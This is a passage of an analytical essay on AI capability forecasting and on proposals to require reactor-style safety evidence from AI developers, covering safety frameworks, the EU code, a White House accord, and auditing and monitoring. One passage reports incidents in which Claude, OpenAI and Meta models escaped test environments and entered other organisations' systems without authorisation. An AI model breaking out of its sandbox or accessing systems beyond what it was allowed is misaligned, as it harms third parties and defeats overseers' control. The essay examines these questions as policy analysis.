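It is too early to check these dates. The revisions show how uncertain the earlier dates were, since experts changed their expectations by a year or more because of a single report, within three months of an update in which they had felt more confident. The weaknesses of METR's measurements also affect the dates, because the project's original model used time horizons to estimate how much computation an Automated Coder would need.

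### From a trend to a particular model

Forecasters were most accurate when predicting the record score on an existing benchmark about a year ahead. Most of their larger errors were underestimates, as with Cybench, company revenues, the original METR trend and Cotra's forecast for 2026. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, public concern and, in Greenblatt's case, the immediate effect of more reinforcement learning. Raising every forecast to correct for excessive caution would have made those three errors worse.

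A trend can also hold across many models and fail at the next one. *Think Fast* used results up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The paper predicted that it would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that the model's horizon in September 2026 was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks were almost too easy for the model, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, was above the forecast for 2028.

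Benchmark trends cannot predict an ability that nobody is measuring. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the base model it trained by reinforcement learning alone increasingly checked its own reasoning and tried other approaches, though DeepSeek had not taught it to do either. The text the model learned from probably contained examples of these habits, so the training may have strengthened them rather than created them. In either case, a forecast of the model's mathematics score would not have predicted them.

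High scores have also been a poor guide to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from the models' scores on other tests. Some comes from the tasks, because a company's research tasks, unlike METR's, are often neither self-contained nor checkable by a program. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of a professional's normal work.

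Even within METR's own tasks, the horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeded about half the time on average, was a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An exact forecast of the horizon would not have predicted which tasks fell into which group.

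## Proposals to ask AI developers for reactor-style safety evidence

A utility must show a regulator, by calculation, that a reactor would stay within fixed limits in an accident before it can run the plant. Some researchers want AI developers to supply comparable evidence before releasing a powerful model, or even before training it. Existing forecasts don't provide this evidence, because the most accurate ones concern record scores or averages over many tasks, while a safety case has to cover what one particular model could do. So far, developers and governments have based their rules mainly on tests.

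### Thresholds, tests and one forecast

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the frameworks share. Each one sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. The developer promises to test whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, to protect the model's weights against theft and add safeguards to its use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's was in its third version by September 2025.

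The European Union has more detailed rules in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Following it helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but it isn't conclusive proof.

The code requires developers to divide each major risk into tiers and to make one kind of forecast, an estimate of when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies, but they have to state their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also suggests forecasting general trends, such as how much computation developers will use, as background to the analysis of a risk.

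This is a forecast of a date, like those of the AI Futures Project, not a calculation of what a planned model will do. Developers should be able to make it better than outsiders can, since they know their own training plans and scaling laws. But the code's regular review of a framework covers only whether the procedures suit the risks and whether the company followed them, and doesn't expressly include comparing old estimates with what happened. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework and could make that comparison.

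The rest of the assessment depends on tests and monitoring. Developers run quick tests at trigger points chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of training computation. They must fully assess the model at least once before putting it on the market. Because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, the code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation and a safety margin. An example framework that METR (2025) wrote to fit the code includes both.

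American rules are looser. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking the president to publish the framework for these reviews, without which outsiders could not tell what evidence the reviewers wanted.

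On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
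- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

The external auditor is the main addition to the evidence, because someone outside the company would check whether its monitoring works. None of the four layers includes a forecast. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

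The companies later agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The hiring deadline is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors could check against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

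### Training first, analysis afterwards

In the United States, a company that wants to build a reactor has traditionally submitted a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit and a final one to get an operating licence. The regulator can refuse at either stage, and the first comes before the plant is built. An AI developer trains the model, tests it, adds safeguards and then decides whether to release it. The full assessment that the EU's code requires is possible only after the developer has spent most of the money.

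The difference is not absolute. Regulators will have to decide on X-energy's construction permit before commissioning tests can measure the actual reactor. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU's code for AI covers decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it, so a bad result at a trigger point could stop a training run. Tests at a trigger point resemble the nightly foil readings taken during construction in Chicago, not the calculation that a reactor designer submits before construction starts.

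The order of the steps matters more if a model can do harm before its release. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Testing a model that can use a computer already involves operating it. A safety analysis required just before release would come too late for such incidents, whereas the accord's first layer at least covers the training period.

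### Understanding and precautions in Chicago

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that audits and committees would help much. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists what was missing when Fermi's group built the first reactor. The reactor had no metal vessel or containment building. Young men who had dropped out of high school stacked the bricks while they waited to be drafted. Arthur Compton, who hosted the project, had avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

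The pile nevertheless did what Fermi had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to his understanding of the chain reaction. He knew that the reaction would grow exponentially once the pile passed a certain size, and that the smaller piles had given no direct experience of this. He also knew that he had to stay well below the point at which delayed neutrons no longer slowed the growth. They argue that inspectors and a safety handbook would not have made the pile safe if nobody had understood the bricks. They think people are very far from having even a fraction of that understanding of AI.

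They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 produced an explosion three times as powerful as expected because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would do nothing. In Chicago, as the number of neutrons grew, an unknown effect might have pushed k up faster than anyone could respond with cadmium.

Xenon poisoning at Hanford was a surprise of this type. It stopped the reactor instead of destroying it because xenon happens to lower k, not because the designers understood the effect.

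Yudkowsky and Soares also draw too sharp a contrast between understanding and procedure. Fermi's group had cadmium strips and an emergency rod, even if no inspector had demanded them, and the physicists could choose effective precautions because they knew what might go wrong. At Chernobyl the understanding existed, but the operating rules never included the proposed limit on withdrawing the control rods.

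Their argument is strongest where it identifies what AI lacks. Developers can forecast a model's loss, but they have no quantity like k, which is known to approach a particular value before a reactor's behaviour changes. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests on time, but can't confirm that the tests measured the right quantity if nobody knows which quantity to watch.

### Who has to prove what

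Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, draws a different conclusion from the same ignorance. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, he points out that AI used to be more predictable. Its designers combined components they understood, as nuclear engineers do, and could usually tell beforehand whether a change would improve performance. This stopped being true when developers began to train large neural networks end to end.

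Russell would not lower the standard of proof for that reason. He told the senators that providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches have to show that their products meet stated safety criteria before selling them. Under this rule, an AI developer that can't show this because it lacks a theory has to keep its product off the market. If companies could instead release anything nobody had shown to be dangerous, the public would bear the risk created by the lack of a theory.

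Russell acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He also acknowledged that there was no accepted AI design with reasonably assured safety properties, as there is for standard nuclear plants. He therefore proposed minimum rules based on behaviour. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers or gave guidance on making biological weapons would have to be removed from the market. Every provider would also need a proven way to switch off its system and all copies. He described such rules as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

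These rules don't require anyone to predict abilities from a training plan, but a developer would still have to show that a finished model will not do certain things, and tests alone can't show that. Russell's group found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated far above the world's best players by playing in an unusual but legal style. The programs' records against strong opponents hadn't revealed this weakness. In reactor terms, the unusual games lay outside the validated range, and nobody had known where that range ended.

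By 2026 Russell wanted regulators to step in earlier. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarises a newspaper column in which he called for licences, with minimum safety standards, before companies build the most advanced systems. Reactor licensing follows the same order, but for AI it would require predictions that developers can't yet make. A regulator could work only from the planned amount of computation, trends, and tests of earlier models. Russell also told NDTV that the head of one AI company had described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

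Russell is also a co-author of a more technical proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It has three parts:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
2. a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

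Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model would contain the equations for pressure and temperature, and the specification would be a maximum pressure. The verifier would show that the chance of exceeding that maximum is below, say, one in a million, whatever the AI system does within its permitted range.

This plan requires a prediction of how the world in which the AI acts will behave, but not of how capable the AI will be. For a chemical plant, engineers already have much of the physics. The plan is therefore closer to a reactor calculation than anything developers now do, but it has the same weakness. The guarantee from the 59 random runs of a loss-of-coolant calculation covers only the code's results, not any process the code leaves out. Similarly, a proof that relied on a world model without xenon-135 would not have covered what happened at Hanford.

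The difficulty grows with the range of things a system does. A general assistant writes to people, so a world model would have to cover how they respond. No equations predict those responses nearly as accurately as thermal-hydraulic models predict conditions in a reactor. For the foreseeable future, the proposal looks most useful for AI systems that do a narrow job in a setting engineers already know how to model, which are not the systems Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

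### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

AI is often compared with nuclear technology, but most comparisons don't involve safety calculations. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four groups, three of which concern the first years of the nuclear age, strategy between rival powers, and international agencies and treaties. Only the fourth group, on safety rules within a country, draws on the regulation of nuclear power, and she describes this group as relatively new.

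The count excludes works that discuss the comparison but don't examine a nuclear case in any depth or don't make recommendations. Many more people have made the comparison than it includes, and it probably under-represents outright critics.

Hatz reports the critics' objections that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that software is harder to detect than uranium. The critics also object that private companies lead in AI, that people disagree about its risks, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Several of these objections apply much more to weapons treaties than to reactor licensing. Private companies build and run American reactors too, and a licensing body doesn't have to search for applicants. But rapid development and disagreement about risks are problems for any regulator. Works in the fourth group add that AI systems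 are opaque and that it may be unclear what "safe" means for them.

She replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ. It can supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid, or make bold policies easier to discuss, and we also learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of the research, but it is less helpful to a legislator deciding whether to copy a particular rule, because it counts the comparison as useful whether or not the rule would work for AI.

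The works on domestic safety mostly borrow institutions: risk thresholds, a single strong regulator, audits, liability and accident reporting. One of them, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposes "affirmative safety", in which developers must show that certain risks are below agreed levels. This is close to Russell's position. Others suggest that private auditors could examine a company's governance and security while a public body tests the most safety-critical abilities. The White House accord gives no public body such a role, since each company hires its own auditor.

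The NRC can ask a utility for a calculation because the simulation codes, test facilities and scaling analyses needed to produce it exist. If a legislature set up an identical agency for AI now, its staff would be reviewing test results and fitted curves instead.

### Licences before validation

The history of reactor regulation can also be used to argue against proposals that cite it. American regulators licensed large reactors long before anyone had validated the codes used to model loss-of-coolant accidents. Eleven plants were running when the Semiscale results came out in 1971, seven years before the first nuclear test in LOFT. A rule that kept AI models off the market until someone had a validated theory of their abilities would be stricter than anything the Atomic Energy Commission imposed on reactors.

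Supporters of the comparison can reply that the commission made utilities allow for what they didn't know. The 1974 rule required pessimistic assumptions, and the interim criteria before it had already forced some plants to run at lower power. The commission could write such rules because its staff knew which quantities mattered and in which direction an error would be dangerous. For example, they knew it was dangerous to underestimate decay heat or to overestimate how much emergency water would reach the core rather than escape through the break.

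AI developers also know some of the directions in which errors are dangerous. They could assume that outsiders will improve a model substantially after its release, and take precautions at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous, as METR and Davidson's team recommended. But it is hard to decide how much improvement to assume. A 20% allowance for decay heat was generous because physicists already knew the figure fairly well. Estimates of the gain from better use and further training range from nothing to several thousandfold, so an allowance big enough to be safe might rule out nearly every model, and a smaller one would be a guess.

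The commission was also partly lucky, since nobody knew in 1974 how wide the margins were. The episode supports using pessimistic rules under uncertainty more than waiting for a finished theory. It does not support releasing a system based on trends alone, which is roughly how the reactor industry had practised "design by extrapolation" before the commission's staff grew worried.

### The people who use the model

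Unlike the temperature of a fuel rod, which depends on the plant, the harm an AI model does depends heavily on who uses it and for what. The same answer about a virus can help a doctor or an attacker. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on the safety of nuclear plants' software, has made this point since 2023. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, she argued that nobody can assess a system's hazards without first defining the conditions in which people will use it. Makers of self-driving cars do this when they specify the roads and weather a car can handle.

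Khlaaf supports nuclear-style assurance for AI but rejects the usual reason for it, the risk of human extinction. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), an essay for Time magazine, she called that risk hypothetical and unproven. She argued that companies that compare their products to nuclear technology should provide evidence as detailed as nuclear regulators demand, starting with the harms that existing systems can cause. One can therefore support requiring such evidence without agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares about the stakes.

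Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan shift attention even further from the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving fast, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of next year's test scores would leave out most of what a government needs to know.

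But reactor safety also depends on people. At Three Mile Island the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and at Chernobyl they withdrew nearly all the control rods. Engineers therefore set operating limits and analyse what happens within them. The EU's code takes a small step in this direction, since developers are supposed to consider the software around a model and the computation available to it. However, a developer can't enforce operating limits on a model whose weights anyone can download.

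Slow adoption also offers little protection against some of the harms in the safety frameworks. An attacker needs only one copy of a capable model, whether or not the economy has reorganised around AI. In the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed, the models went beyond their test environments before any customer was involved. A model's abilities therefore matter even if Kapoor and his colleagues are right about the economy.

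### Measuring instead of predicting

Developers could do without much of this prediction if they released models in stages and watched what happened. They might start with a few trusted users and widen access only if they found no misuse. Reactor operators also raise the power of a new plant in steps, and Fermi's group found the layer at which the pile would become critical mainly by taking measurements as it grew. The trigger points and continued monitoring in the EU's code work in the same way.

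This worked in Chicago for reasons that don't all apply to AI. The physicists knew from theory that the foil readings would show how close the pile was to critical size. The readings changed steadily from one layer to the next, and a single strip of cadmium could undo the last step. An AI developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but not to one that it has published or that someone has stolen.

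Progress may also be unsteady, since some abilities improve smoothly while others stay flat and then climb. If a developer tests only after every tenfold increase in computation, a model could go from failing at a task to succeeding between two tests. Staged development could still work with closer trigger points, because tests cost far less than training. Sudden improvement is a stronger objection to relying on user reports, because the users who find a dangerous ability may not report it.

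Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the results, and the measurements at Ignalina did not prevent the Chernobyl accident. The accord's internal team and board committee are meant to ensure that companies fix the problems they find. Whether that happens depends on the companies, and a better forecast would not predict it.

### A limit to measure against

Even an excellent forecast of an AI model's capabilities would have to be compared with a safety limit. Reactor engineers compare the peak cladding temperature with a limit of 2,200°F, but AI has no agreed equivalent. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the EU's code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they can't relax them just before a release. Each developer still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the code and reach opposite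 decisions about models with identical abilities.

AI has no agreed number yet, but regulators could hold hearings to set one. They used their judgment to set the 2,200°F limit for reactor fuel cladding after long hearings, while the evidence still had gaps.

A dispute over AI safety evidence would have less data to draw on than the reactor dispute did. Oak Ridge had tested the actual alloy, so both sides were arguing over a known link between temperature and damage. For AI, the corresponding link would be between a test score and the chance of a disaster. No experiment has established what score on a virology test makes an epidemic more likely, or by how much, and some of the experiments that might do so would be dangerous.

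Russell's rules on behaviour avoid the problem by banning certain acts outright. People can agree more easily that a system must not copy itself than on how much expertise is too much. But a ban doesn't measure how close a system is to breaking it. A cladding temperature of 1,500°F is closer to the limit than one of 1,000°F, whereas a model that has never copied itself may be one improvement away from doing so or far from it. AISI's simulated 32-step attack provides a measure more like temperature, because testers can count how many steps a model completes, but nobody has yet agreed on a limit.
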